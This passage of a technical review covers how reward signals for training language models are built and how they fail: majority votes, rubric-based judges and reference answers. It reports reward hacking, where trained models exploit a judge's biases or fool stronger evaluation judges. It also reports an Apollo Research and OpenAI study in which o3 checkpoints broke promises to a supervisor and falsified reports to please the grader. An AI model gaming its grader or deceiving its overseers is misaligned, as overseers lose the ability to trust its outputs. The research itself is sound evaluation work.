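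This supports the idea that a model can be a better checker than solver, but the comparison was easy, since entropy rewards were among the less stable methods in the earlier tests. The checking was also fragile, as Qwen3-1.7B-Base succeeded with only one of two checking prompts. The version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both and went from just over 60% to more than 80%. He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward. Arithmetic constrains the verdict, but the model being trained still issues it, so the reward is less grounded than one from a program that evaluates the expression.

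### Why wrong votes can still help

Training on majority votes has also produced gains that sharpening can't explain. In Zuo and colleagues' experiments, the trained model's single answers were more accurate on average than the original model's majority votes. If training had only reinforced the original model's most common answer to each question, the trained model could not have been more accurate than those votes.

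Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the explanation lies in batching. A training step sums the updates from many questions and applies the total to one set of parameters. At the batch sizes they examined, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect on the model's output for its own question, and the harm depends on whether errors from different questions push the parameters in the same direction.

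Errors in unrelated directions largely cancel. If 256 questions each contribute an error of length 1 in a random direction, the total error has a length of about 16, the square root of 256. If each question also contributes a useful push of length 0.15 in the same direction, the pushes add up to about 38.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues computed the updates from votes and from true answers on the same responses, using five Qwen and Llama models. After they corrected for sampling noise, the two expected updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

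They then deliberately flipped a random 20% of the true-answer rewards, and the expected update kept its direction. When they instead chose the 20% by response length, penalizing the longest correct responses and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, the update's cosine with the correct update fell to 0.29 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). At 31% the cosine was negative, so the update pointed partly the wrong way. This matters for judges as well as votes, because a judge that gives long or confident answers higher scores makes the same error on every prompt.

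Good individual updates didn't produce an equally good model. Over 20 steps, voting raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on single MATH-500 answers by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2 points gained with true answers. But the accuracy of its 64-sample vote rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, against 84.5% with true answers. Voting had mostly made the model give its most common answer more reliably. It also corrected some wrong majorities. Of 66 hard problems outside the training set whose majority answer was wrong at the start, 13 had a correct one by step 20, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. These runs were short and used a single Qwen model, so they don't conflict with the later collapse that He and colleagues observed.

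### When a wrong answer locks in

Average accuracy can rise while accuracy falls on many individual questions. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked each question through TTRL training on several models and tests. The models reliably solved 44.5% of the questions both before and after training. Only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved, while accuracy fell on 21.6%. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, accuracy fell on 53.8% of the questions even though the average rose from 43.9% to 52.1%.

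On the questions this Llama model ended up getting wrong or answering less accurately, the right answer initially won about 58% of the votes. By the last third of training it won almost none, and once it lost the lead on a question, it rarely regained it. Lin and colleagues use the term "extinction window" for the early period when the right answer is still competitive. They track it with the flip rate, the share of questions whose winning answer changes from one step to the next. The flip rate falls as the votes settle, whether they settle on right or wrong answers.

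These losses look much worse than any in Wilson and colleagues' runs, where 4.4% of the hard problems lost a correct majority. Differences in training data may explain part of the gap. Lin and colleagues' models voted repeatedly on the same test questions, while Wilson and colleagues trained on a large problem set and tested on other problems. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate when prompts repeat, and recommend fresh, varied ones. A small set can preserve the model's general ability while locking in wrong answers to its own questions, so this advice can be consistent with He and colleagues' finding that small sets are safer.

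Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, derived the odds of each outcome. When two answers start close together, chance differences in the first few groups of samples decide which one wins, and from then on the reward widens the lead. In the simplest case, where an update to one answer doesn't affect the others, the runner-up's chance of winning is approximately

P(Z > gap ÷ (σ√η))

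The gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' starting probabilities, η is the step size, σ measures the noise in the votes, and Z is a standard normal variable. In the paper's example, with eight samples per vote, the runner-up wins 30% of the time. By the same formula, doubling the gap or quartering the step size would reduce this to about 15%. Smaller steps therefore make the answer that leads at the start more likely to win, even if it is wrong.

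In a real network, changing one answer's score also changes the others, so Hwang and colleagues measured these effects before training and used them to simulate how the answers would compete. They tested the forecasts on ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, with 500 questions for each of three models. The forecasts were more accurate than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes. In the sets that they kept training for 300 steps, an answer reached 95% probability on 1,792 questions, and none of those questions later changed its winner.

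The answer that initially had the most votes won 83% of the time when the model trained on each question alone, but 68% when it trained on 64 questions together. This fits Wilson and colleagues' view that training on other questions affects which answer wins, although a new winner may be wrong too. All of these answers were single letters, and the researchers leave open whether the law holds for long reasoning, where many different solutions can lead to the same final answer.

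### Repairs to the vote

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a plain vote reduces dozens of responses to one winning answer and ignores the rest. Several fixes are meant to recover some of that information.

In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) link responses that share an answer, with stronger links if their reasoning is similar and the model was confident when writing them. They take the label from the best-connected group, which need not be the largest. On question B, without the confidence adjustment, the two right responses would have to be linked more than three times as strongly as the four wrong ones. This threshold falls if the model is more confident in the right responses and rises if it is more confident in the wrong ones.

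Across 42 combinations of model and test, CoRE improved accuracy by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for plain voting. In three comparisons, it reached voting's final accuracy in 54–70% fewer steps. Its largest advantage over voting, 7.5 points, was with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GPQA, where CoRE scored 28.7% and voting 21.2%. Guessing would score 25%, so that result is weak evidence for CoRE.

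Lin and colleagues' fix, TTRL-Guard, reduces the weight of unstable votes, gives a small reward to common minority answers, and skips some updates on questions where the votes have settled after disagreement. It beat plain voting by 2.1 to 5.1 points on average, depending on the model. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it cut the share of questions on which the model got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%.

Both methods still rely on the model's own responses, so neither can help if the model consistently gives the same wrong answer with high confidence. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with a tool, and this outside evidence can overturn a wrong answer that most responses share.

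### Essays, advice and code

Voting requires a rule for deciding when two responses agree. For mathematics, a program can compare the final answers. But eight essays on the same prompt will all differ, so a vote on the exact text is an eight-way tie. If the program breaks the tie by taking the first essay on its list, that essay gets a large advantage regardless of its quality, and the reward is effectively random.

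Code is an intermediate case. Two programs can behave identically without sharing a line, and *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) suggests that voting on code would first need a measure of whether programs are equivalent. Its experiments used four confidence rewards, which don't need such a measure. These rewards helped early in training but risked reinforcing wrong solutions later.

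Essays could be grouped by meaning. He and colleagues describe a method, EMPO, that groups responses this way and rewards each one according to the size of its group. But agreement is weaker evidence of quality when a task has many good answers. Suppose seven of eight replies about a sore neck recommend stretching and holding the phone higher, and the eighth adds that numbness needs a doctor's attention. The eighth is the best reply, but it either joins the group and earns nothing extra for the warning or stands alone and loses the vote. If the seven also repeat a popular medical myth, the vote rewards the myth too. The same myth would probably appear in answers to related prompts, so the errors wouldn't cancel across the batch.

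Confidence rewards can be computed for any text without comparing responses. For an essay, however, they would mostly reward predictable wording, and the model could get a higher reward by repeating itself.

### When self-agreement is enough

Self-agreement can replace an answer key for a while if answers are short and easy to compare, the model's most common answer is usually right, and its mistakes differ from question to question. The best case is a short training run on a small set of contest problems, with a model that already solves many of them. Even then, the main benefit is likely to be more reliable single answers, and a developer who can sample 64 responses per question could get much of that benefit by majority vote, without training.

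Collapse came anywhere from step 14 to about step 1,000 depending on the model and settings, so no fixed number of training steps is safe. The voting reward can't show when to stop because it keeps rising after accuracy has started to fall. A developer therefore needs held-out questions with known answers. With 200 of them, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is precise enough to detect a collapse but not a slow loss of a point or two.

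Hwang and colleagues suggest that their forecasts could help choose which questions to label, by identifying those whose outcome is still undecided. That would use labels efficiently when the vote is close, but it would miss questions on which the model is already confidently wrong. Finding those requires checking some of the confident answers too.

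## Rubrics as Rewards and the splitting of judgments into criteria

A judge can answer the same yes-or-no questions about each essay in a set, even though a program can't take a vote among them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned such questions into a training reward for medicine and science, and several later experiments reuse its data.

"Rubrics as Rewards" used about 20,000 prompts in medicine and about 20,000 in science, all with reference answers. GPT-4o (for medicine) or o3-mini (for science) read each question with its reference answer and wrote a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. The model labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a likely mistake. No clinician wrote these rubrics, so any expert knowledge in them had to come from the reference answers, some of which came from stronger models.

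Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In one, the judge decides each criterion separately and a program adds up the weights:

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

In the other, the judge reads the whole rubric, decides how much each criterion counts, and gives a single grade from 1 to 10, which a program rescales to between 0 and 1.

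### One rubric and two responses

One of the published medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, a standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of dose), but treatment should start with about 150 mEq because rapid correction is risky. The table lists four of the rubric's seven criteria in shortened form, with their original weights. The responses are invented.

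| Criterion | Weight | First response | Changed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains why the first dose is only part of the total | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fails to mention the risks of rapid overcorrection | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Points | | 9 | 14 |

The first response gives the calculation and the starting dose, then stops. Dividing its 9 points by the 14 positive points available, as HealthBench does, gives a reward of 0.64.

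The changed response has two more sentences. The first explains that doctors initially give only part of the total because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. The second recommends injecting the remaining 630 mEq all at once if the blood is still acidic after four hours, which could cause that overcorrection. The reward rises to 1.00 because the explanation earns all five extra points. None of the seven criteria covers the recommendation, so training could reinforce it along with the explanation.

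Negative weights can also push a score above 1. Gunjal and colleagues' formula divides by the sum of all the weights, here 13, so a perfect response would score 1.08. In training, they prevented this by phrasing pitfalls as mistakes to avoid and giving them a positive weight of 0.9. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. With these weights, the two responses would score 0.56 and 1.00.

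Rubric writers can easily give a criterion's weight the wrong sign. One criterion in the science example published in *Rubrics as Rewards* requires the answer *not* to make a certain mistake, yet its original weight is −1, so a literal calculation would penalize an answer for avoiding the mistake. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which reversed rubrics cut a score from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics lowered it much less.

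### Gains over a bare judge

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The version in which the judge gave one overall grade did best. Compared with using a judge without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% in HealthBench score and up to 7% in accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions.

The smaller gain, on GPQA, is more convincing because GPQA has an answer key. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and also graded the HealthBench test, though with criteria written by physicians. If the model had learned to exploit that judge's mistakes, its HealthBench score would have risen too.

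In another comparison, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Bare judge | 23.9% |
| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

Two-thirds of the 12-point gain came without any reference answer. The gain didn't depend much on a strong rubric writer either, since rubrics from Qwen-7B-Instruct led to a score of 31.9%. An explicit list of criteria seems to help by itself. But HealthBench also scores answers against lists, so the test favors a model that has learned to cover many points.

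The finer details of the rubrics mattered less. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. The table above gives 35.9% for what appears to be the same full setup, so differences of a point or two mean little. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that useful pitfalls are hard to generate because the writer has to predict the model's mistakes. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, and using the same four generic criteria for every prompt also did worse than writing rubrics for each question.

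### Narrow criteria and checkable criteria

A criterion can be very specific and still leave a program unable to decide it.

| Criterion | What it takes to decide |
|---|---|
| Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 | A program can extract the numbers and repeat the multiplication |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | A program can find "150 mEq", but a reader has to tell a recommendation from a warning |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | A reader has to decide whether a sentence counts as an explanation |
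| Contains no medically incorrect statements | Someone has to check every claim |

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) builds this distinction into the rubric. A criterion is "verifiable" if a program can compare content extracted from the response with a known target. The remaining criteria are "fuzzy" and go to a judge with a written reference for each.

Splitting a judgment into criteria makes each question smaller but gives the judge no new evidence. The criterion about 150 mEq is partly grounded because the number comes from the reference answer, but a judge asked whether a response contains medical errors can still rely only on what it learned in training. Some systems therefore build rubrics from search results, and Kimi K2's developers combined rubrics with a judge trained on tasks with known answers.

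A narrow question doesn't ensure that the verdict depends on the response. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything needed to meet the credited criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits, respectively. Some deletions may have been incomplete, but that seems unlikely to explain rates this high.

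In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a heart procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit for asking.

### The training judge against stronger judges

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked how such errors affect a whole training run. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the reward kept rising to the end, while the score from their panel of three frontier models stopped improving after about step 250. On a separate HealthBench test graded by GPT-4.1, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the HealthBench score reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

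An ordinary accuracy test would have given little sign of this difference. Against about 3,200 verdicts by medical experts, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel models scored between 79.7 and 80.9, so GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training judge, agreed with the experts about as closely as the panel models did. However, the experts judged responses from older GPT-4 models, so these scores don't establish that the panel stays reliable on responses shaped by training.

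*Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which models trained against reasoning judges also learned to fool the stronger judge used only for evaluation. The models reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing test.

Wang and colleagues, who had separated a judge's score into quality, bias and noise, avoided much of this uncertainty by adding a known bias. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B graded responses normally, and another added a bonus of 0.5 for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The trained model exploited the bonus in six of eight setups, starting between step 68 and step 478. It exploited features sooner when they tended to accompany good responses early in training. In four of the six cases, the model was worse at the task after training than before. With the self-praise bonus, its HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1, while the same training without a bonus raised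 it to 47.4.

Similar divergences appeared in other experiments. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, the reward rose while the score from three stronger judges fell. This happened with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as the training judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compared the training judge with a stronger one every 20 steps and found that the training score kept rising after the stronger judge's score had peaked. Randomly leaving out about 30% or 50% of the criteria reduced the problem without lowering peak scores. All responses in a group were scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stayed comparable.

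Even a judge that applies the rubric well can reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, then had a panel of three models compare it with the untrained model on medical prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. After training, responses were nearly three times as long. On a seven-point scale, their completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80.

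This is partly because criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. A model could therefore raise its score by adding facts and disclaimers, and would lose little if some were wrong.

The preference for the untrained model was so strong partly because the panel's instructions for judging without a rubric were to count false claims and mark down long lists containing errors. The preference was weaker on HealthBench. Excluding ties, a majority of the panel preferred the untrained model on 57% of HealthBench prompts, compared with 82% of prompts in the original set.

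### Judge accuracy and usefulness for training

Zhang, Li and colleagues (September 2026) found in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* that accuracy alone doesn't determine a judge's value, so developers can't simply pick the judge that agrees best with experts. They trained two small Qwen models on Gunjal and colleagues' data and had the judge either mark each criterion true or false or rate it from 0 to 10.

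With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons, although they were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings where the team measured accuracy. This is probably because ratings create fewer ties. If one response partly explains the reduced dose and another explains it fully, a true-or-false judge may accept both, while ratings of 6 and 9 let GRPO favor the better one.

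This finding needs some caution because the two accuracy figures don't measure quite the same thing. The researchers compared true-or-false verdicts with a majority vote of three stronger models, but compared ratings with those models' average rating. Most of the training gains were also small. With the weaker Qwen2.5-3B judge, ratings did better in only three of eight comparisons, so finer scores seem to help mainly when the judge can use them sensibly.

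Asking for the verdict before the explanation gave the best or joint-best result in 12 of 16 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge writes its explanation first, a mistake in the explanation can lead to a wrong verdict.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) kept the rubric fixed, varied only the judge, and found that the choice of judge still matters. It proposes using several judges together as the reward.

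### Criteria that stop teaching

Only score differences within a group affect training, so a criterion has no effect when all eight responses meet it or all eight fail it, whatever its weight.

*RuACT* (2026) measured how often this occurs. In medical training with Qwen3-4B, all eight responses met the criterion in 35.69% of observations and none did in 25.19%. In about three-fifths of observations, therefore, the criterion did not distinguish between the responses in a group.

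When every response meets a criterion, RuACT has a model propose narrower criteria and keeps up to three on which the current responses differ. The original criterion keeps half its weight and the new ones share the rest. This restores a difference in reward, which is useful only if it favors better responses. On fresh responses, agreement between the rewards and an independent model's quality scores rose from 57.74% to 60.77%. Shuffling the new verdicts lowered agreement to 53.62%. The new criteria carry some information about quality, but not much.

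When none of a model's responses meets a criterion, the model may still be able to meet it if told to. In a test of 100 such cases, stating the criterion in the prompt raised the success rate from 1.13% to 91.25%. RuACT uses a copy of the model with the criteria in its prompt as a teacher, but only when the copy's response beats all those written without the criteria. RuACT averaged 59.12% across four medical and science tests, compared with 56.52% for ordinary GRPO.

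Mahmoud and colleagues found something similar. Their untrained model scored 0.75 with the medical panel when its prompt included the rubric and 0.25 when it didn't. Under the weak judge, no trained checkpoint they tested scored above 0.38 without the rubric. The untrained model could evidently already do much of what the rubrics reward.

*MetaRubric* changes the rubric for a different reason, to stop the judge from giving credit for missing content. The judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the response meets it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score. Between stages of training, the system gives more weight to the types of criteria that the model fails most often and rewrites ambiguous criteria. For example, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's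 location". It accepts only rewrites that preserve the original requirement and improve agreement with a reference panel on held-out responses.

MetaRubric's accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, was 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than that of ordinary GRPO with a fixed judge, but only 0.2 to 1.8 points higher than that of the best competing training algorithm. Each setup was run once.

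### Training models to side with the grader

In the examples so far, the model has learned particular habits that a judge overvalues. A model could also learn, more generally, to work out what its grader wants and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that tries to please the grader behaves the same as one that tries to help the user whenever the grader rewards helpful behavior.

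The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of it, each on a different set of invented articles, memos and papers. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy was then given a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but breaking the promise would let it finish.

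They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, also showed a much larger gap at the late checkpoint.

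The team also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew during training, while conflicts between users and leadership had much less effect. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. The method is also imperfect. When Højmark and colleagues tried it on a model trained to please users, three of four evaluations still suggested a slight preference for the grader. They attribute this mainly to that model's training.

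These were coding tasks without rubrics, so the size of the effect may not carry over. If rubric training encourages the same tendency, fixing individual criteria would not remove it, because the model would adapt to whatever the new rubric appeared to reward.

### The cost of rubrics and judge calls

Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics contain about 150,000 criteria. A model can write them in roughly 20,000 calls, one per prompt. At two minutes per criterion, people would need 5,000 hours to write them. Developers do this work only once, unless they revise the rubrics during training.

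Judging takes more compute because it continues throughout the run. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt and trained for 300 steps with a batch size of 96. If that batch size counts prompts, the judge graded 460,800 responses. This requires 460,800 calls if the judge gives each response one overall grade, or about 3.5 million if it grades each criterion in a separate call.

Asking for all the separate verdicts in one call uses fewer calls, but Zhang and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings, and training with it produced the better model in only six of 16 comparisons. The 3B judge became more lenient, especially on criteria in the first part and middle of the list. In one science setup, the share of groups in which every response got the same reward rose from 2.6% to 33.8%. GPT-OSS-20B was much less affected, so a developer who wants to save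 on calls may need a better judge.

Checking the judge takes far fewer model calls than training does. Mahmoud and colleagues graded about a million responses in their medical runs. Their panel of three models checked 300 prompts every 25 steps, or about 18,000 calls over a run if each call covers a whole rubric. Frontier models cost more per call, but the panel's calls number less than 2% of the training calls, and its checks would have shown that the weak judge's reward stopped tracking quality about halfway through the run.

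## Reference answers for open-ended responses

Gunjal and colleagues used reference answers to write rubrics, but a judge still had to apply those rubrics to every response. A program can instead compare each response with the reference, which removes the judge from training. Choosing what to compare is the hard part, because two good answers to an open-ended question may share few words.

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards (RLVRR). The method compares responses with reference answers only on selected keywords and measurable features of style.

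### Keywords and style checks

Suppose a user asks how to remember to take a daily pill, and the reference is "Set a phone alarm for the same time each day." Before training, a language model reads the question and lists the key points an answer should cover. Here the only key point might be a reliable reminder. For each key point, the model picks keywords of one or two words from the reference, such as "phone alarm", "same time" and "each day". Real references are much longer, and keywords make up about 15% of the text.

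During training, a program finds these keywords in the response and in the reference, keeping their order and any repeats. Each key point then gets a score:

score = length of the longest common subsequence ÷ length of the longer keyword list

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of keywords that appears in the same order in both lists, even with other keywords in between. A response that uses the three keywords once, in order, scores 3 ÷ 3 = 1. Repeating the sequence three times lowers the score to 3 ÷ 9 = 0.33. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded only the share of keywords present, the model wrote very long answers that contained more of them, and its average benchmark score was 17.8 instead of 31.1.

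For style, the language model writes three to six short Python functions that test for features of the reference, such as its length or its use of headings, and gives each a weight. The style score is the total weight of the tests the response passes. The reward is the average of the style score and the mean keyword score, so a response with none of the keywords can still earn 0.5 if it passes every style test.

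### RLVRR against other rewards

Jiang and colleagues trained on 10,000 prompts with three references each. GPT-4o-mini wrote the references, the keywords and the style tests. For each key point, a response gets credit for whichever reference it matches best.

They compared RLVRR with a random reward and with BLEU, a machine translation measure that counts the word sequences a response shares with a reference. They also compared it with RLPR, which depends on the probability the model assigns to the reference after reasoning. The other two rewards came from GPT-4o-mini, used as a rubric judge, and from a reward model, a network trained on preference data to score responses. The last two rows of the table show supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce references token by token. Scores are averages over five open-ended benchmarks.

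| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| Random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| RLPR | 27.5 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| Rubric judge | 28.3 | 37.2 | 43.5 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |
| Fine-tuning, 10,000 prompts | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| Fine-tuning, 100,000 prompts | 30.5 | 38.5 | 44.8 |

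RLVRR did best with all three models, but much of the improvement comes from having references at all. Fine-tuning on the same 10,000 prompts gave the 3B model about four-fifths of RLVRR's gain, and fine-tuning on ten times as many came within 0.6 points of RLVRR.

GPT-4.1-mini graded three of the five benchmarks and part of a fourth. It may give higher scores to answers in the style of GPT-4o-mini, a related model, which would help any method that learns from GPT-4o-mini's answers. The average is also barely affected by one benchmark, because its scores are out of 10 while the others are percentages.

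Only IFEval, which tests whether responses follow instructions about wording and format, is scored entirely by programs. With the 3B model, RLVRR scored 37.7% on IFEval, compared with 35.9% for the larger fine-tuning run and 35.4% for the rubric judge. It still scored 36.6% without the style tests, so its lead doesn't depend on rewarding format directly. With Llama, however, RLVRR raised the IFEval score by only 0.9 points over no training.

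The random reward is a useful control, given how much it improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B in Shao and colleagues' experiments. On open-ended tasks, it added about a point to the Qwen models and severely degraded the Llama model. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found much the same on a partly overlapping set of four benchmarks, where random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B from 34.3 to 35.3 and lowered Qwen2.5-3B from 30.1 to 25.8. Strengthening behaviors the models already had therefore can't explain the gains from references here.

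The two teams disagree about BLEU. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.6 when trained with BLEU as the reward, close to the 45.9 it scored with a reward model and above the 40.0 with fine-tuning. They trained on the 5,000 prompts where the model's first answers had the lowest BLEU scores, while Jiang and colleagues chose prompts at random, which may explain some of the difference. In Chang and colleagues' paper, two co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written each one. One rated the BLEU-trained model at least as good as the reward-model version in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%.

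### One unusual answer under three uses of a reference

Most people would answer the pill question by suggesting some kind of alarm. A response that says "Keep the pills beside your toothbrush, so brushing reminds you" gives good advice that the reference doesn't mention. Another that says "Set a phone alarm for a different time each day" gives worse advice in nearly the same words as the reference.

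BLEU computes four fractions, the shares of the response's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the reference. It multiplies them, takes the fourth root, and applies a penalty if the response is shorter than the reference. For the bad alarm advice, the fractions are 8/10, 6/9, 4/8 and 2/7, which gives a score of 0.53. The toothbrush answer shares only the word "the" and scores about zero. RLVRR's keyword score has the same problem, giving the bad advice 0.67 and the toothbrush answer 0. If the other responses in the group suggest alarms, GRPO will make the toothbrush answer less likely.

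A judge that sees the reference can recognize that the toothbrush does the same job as the alarm, and that changing the time defeats the purpose. But its verdict also depends on its instructions. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tell the judge to check facts against the reference, prefer the answer that matches it more closely and discourage content that goes beyond it. Under those instructions, the toothbrush answer could still lose to an ordinary alarm answer.

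The likelihood reward works differently because it never scores the answer. In the method from Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, the model reasons and then answers, and a program replaces the answer with the reference. The reward is

average probability of the reference's tokens after the reasoning − the same average without the reasoning

with negative values set to zero. Suppose the average is 0.40 without reasoning. If the model reasons only about linking the pill to an existing habit, an alarm may become less likely and the average may fall to 0.35, for a reward of zero. If it considers an alarm first and then decides on the toothbrush, the average may rise to 0.60, for a reward of 0.20. The same reasoning followed by the bad alarm advice would also get 0.20. This matters less for the questions RLPR was built for, which have short answers that usually follow from the reasoning.

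### Results for judges and likelihoods

Shi and colleagues tested 11 open models as judges on five sets of human preferences, with GPT-4o writing most of the references. Without a reference, the judges' average accuracy was 73.7%. A reference with little guidance on using it raised this only to between 74.0% and 74.8%, while a reference with detailed instructions raised it to 79.1%. Weaker judges gained the most, with Llama-3-8B going from 72.3% to 77.5% and Llama-3.1-70B from 85.6% to 85.9%.

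They then fine-tuned two models on references from DeepSeek-V3, had each model judge pairs of its own answers, and trained it further to make the preferred answers more likely. On AlpacaEval, which a GPT-4 model judges, the Llama model's win rate was 73.1% if it had seen the references while judging and 67.5% if it had not. Choosing the better answers by word overlap with the references gave 56.4%. The three methods ranked in the same order for the Qwen model and on a second benchmark. This is good evidence that a judge makes better use of a reference than word overlap does, although model-graded benchmarks may favor model-judged training.

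Likelihood rewards have a further problem with long answers, because multiplying token probabilities gives a number too small to learn from. A 200-token reference with a probability of 0.9 per token has a total probability below one in a billion. RLPR avoids this by averaging the token probabilities, and other methods use logarithms. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on mathematical proofs and general instructions. The trained models predicted the references about as well as after ordinary fine-tuning, but they almost stopped reasoning. On proofs, the Llama model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to about 9.

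The researchers suggest this happens because, at the start, shorter reasoning tends to make the reference answer more likely. Penalizing short reasoning kept the reasoning long but made the results worse. They note that another team, using a related reward, beat fine-tuning after about ten times as much training. RLPR's scores in Jiang and colleagues' table are consistent with this, at only 0.2 to 0.8 points above fine-tuning on the same prompts.

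### Incomplete and wrong references

The toothbrush answer is an example of a common error. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), 5 of 624 factual answers graded against references were wrongly accepted and 66 were wrongly rejected, mostly because the references were incomplete. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) likewise identifies anchoring to the supplied reference as the clearest failure of the judges it tested.

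More references should help, but the gain can be small. RLVRR averaged 31.1 with three references per prompt and 30.7 with one. The gain may have been small because the same model wrote all three references and they tended to make the same points.

There is little sign so far that this makes models less creative overall. On the creative tasks in one benchmark, Chang and colleagues' BLEU-trained model scored 66.7, compared with 67.2 for the reward-model version and 60.4 for fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues found that repeated answers from a model trained with RLVRR were about as varied as those from one trained with a reward model. These results are averages over many answers, though, so a model could score well while losing good ideas that its references lack.

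A wrong reference can train the model to repeat the mistake, unless the judge overrules the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told judges to grade only by the reference provided. With random replacements on science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at grading by the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mainly because judges rejected answers that matched the wrong reference. With plausible replacements, it fell only to 77.1%. GPT-5 stayed at 95.3% or above in both tests.

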